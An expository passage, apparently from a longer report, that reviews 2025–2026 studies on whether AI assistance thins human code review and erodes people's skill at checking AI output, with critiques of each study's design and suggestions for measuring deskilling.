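Software development offers the longest record of output at work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that aimed to double its output with AI. The study measured output in merged pull requests, which are code changes the company has accepted. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026. Company-wide trends account for some of the increase, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.46.

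The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. Nor did the changes get smaller, as they would have if people had split their work to reach the target. But human review became much thinner:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

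Total output at the company roughly tripled, because it also had more developers. For every 100 changes it used to make, it now makes about 310. The number with no human reviewer has risen from about 11 to about 99, roughly a ninefold increase.

This could be over-reliance or a sensible response to better tools. The revert rate isn't enough to tell which, because developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is better than fixing it. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than output as a whole, but the records don't show whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code.

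He and colleagues reasonably interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a security flaw may stay hidden until someone exploits it, and code that nobody understands becomes expensive only when somebody has to change it. To find such problems sooner, the company could ask experienced developers to review a random sample of merged changes without telling them who or what wrote each one.

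Thin review also occurs outside this company. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most code changes made by a person and an AI together in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code submitted 67.5% of these changes, and their changes went through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. If reviewers were concentrating on the riskiest work, changes from non-owners would probably take longer and get more scrutiny.

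### Whether regular use weakens the ability to check

A person can catch a model's errors only with knowledge that didn't come from the model. If using a model every day erodes that knowledge, the person will, over time, be right less often when the model is wrong (a lower b in the accuracy formula), even if their habits don't change.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without the software before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

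This result is more worrying than a survey because it measures performance on real patients. But doctors and patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the patients examined without AI may have been different after the software arrived, or the doctors may have been busier. Even if the software did cause the drop, the doctors may have lost skill, or they may have grown used to having help and looked less carefully without it, which would probably be easier to reverse. Watching a screen for highlighted spots is also quite different from discussing a diagnosis with a language model.

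Randomised experiments can establish cause, but so far they have covered much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some had an assistant built on GPT-5 for about ten minutes while they worked on a series of problems. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. People could skip a problem without penalty.

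| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it. The second experiment fixed this problem by testing people before the assistant appeared. The difference in solved problems shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

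How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the group without access. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so these results don't show that asking for hints protects people. The 12% who had access but reported not using it solved 89%. Neither they nor the group without access had used AI, so the gap between them probably reflects what kind of person declines help.

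The experiments show that a short period of assistance can make people do worse immediately afterwards, but not that anyone lost an ability they had before. People without the assistant had just worked through a series of similar problems, while many of those with it had copied the answers, so the assisted group may have had less practice. Skipping is also an imperfect measure of persistence when pay doesn't depend on the answers, and a doctor whose software fails still has to treat the patient. Liu and colleagues tested people only once, straight after removing the assistant, and say it is unknown whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or builds up with daily use.

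Surveys cover ordinary work over longer periods, but they record what people believe about their own thinking. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers for examples of how they used generative AI at work. Those more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. Many described shifting from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving problems to fitting the AI's answers into their work.

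The survey didn't test how well anyone reasoned, so reports of less effort don't establish less ability. Someone who spends less thought on routine emails may have more left for difficult decisions. The survey also can't show whether trusting a tool leads people to check less, because people who dislike checking may be drawn to tools they feel they can trust. Self-reports are particularly doubtful here, as the experiments with pilots and council members showed.

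An employer can measure loss of skill directly if it starts testing staff before they get the model. Staff would work through a set of cases without the model, then a comparable set every few months, and the employer would compare their results with those of colleagues who don't have the model yet. Some cases should include errors in a model's output for staff to find, because the ability to solve problems and the ability to spot mistakes may fade at different rates. If scores fall, regular practice without the model may restore them, though work would be slower on those days.
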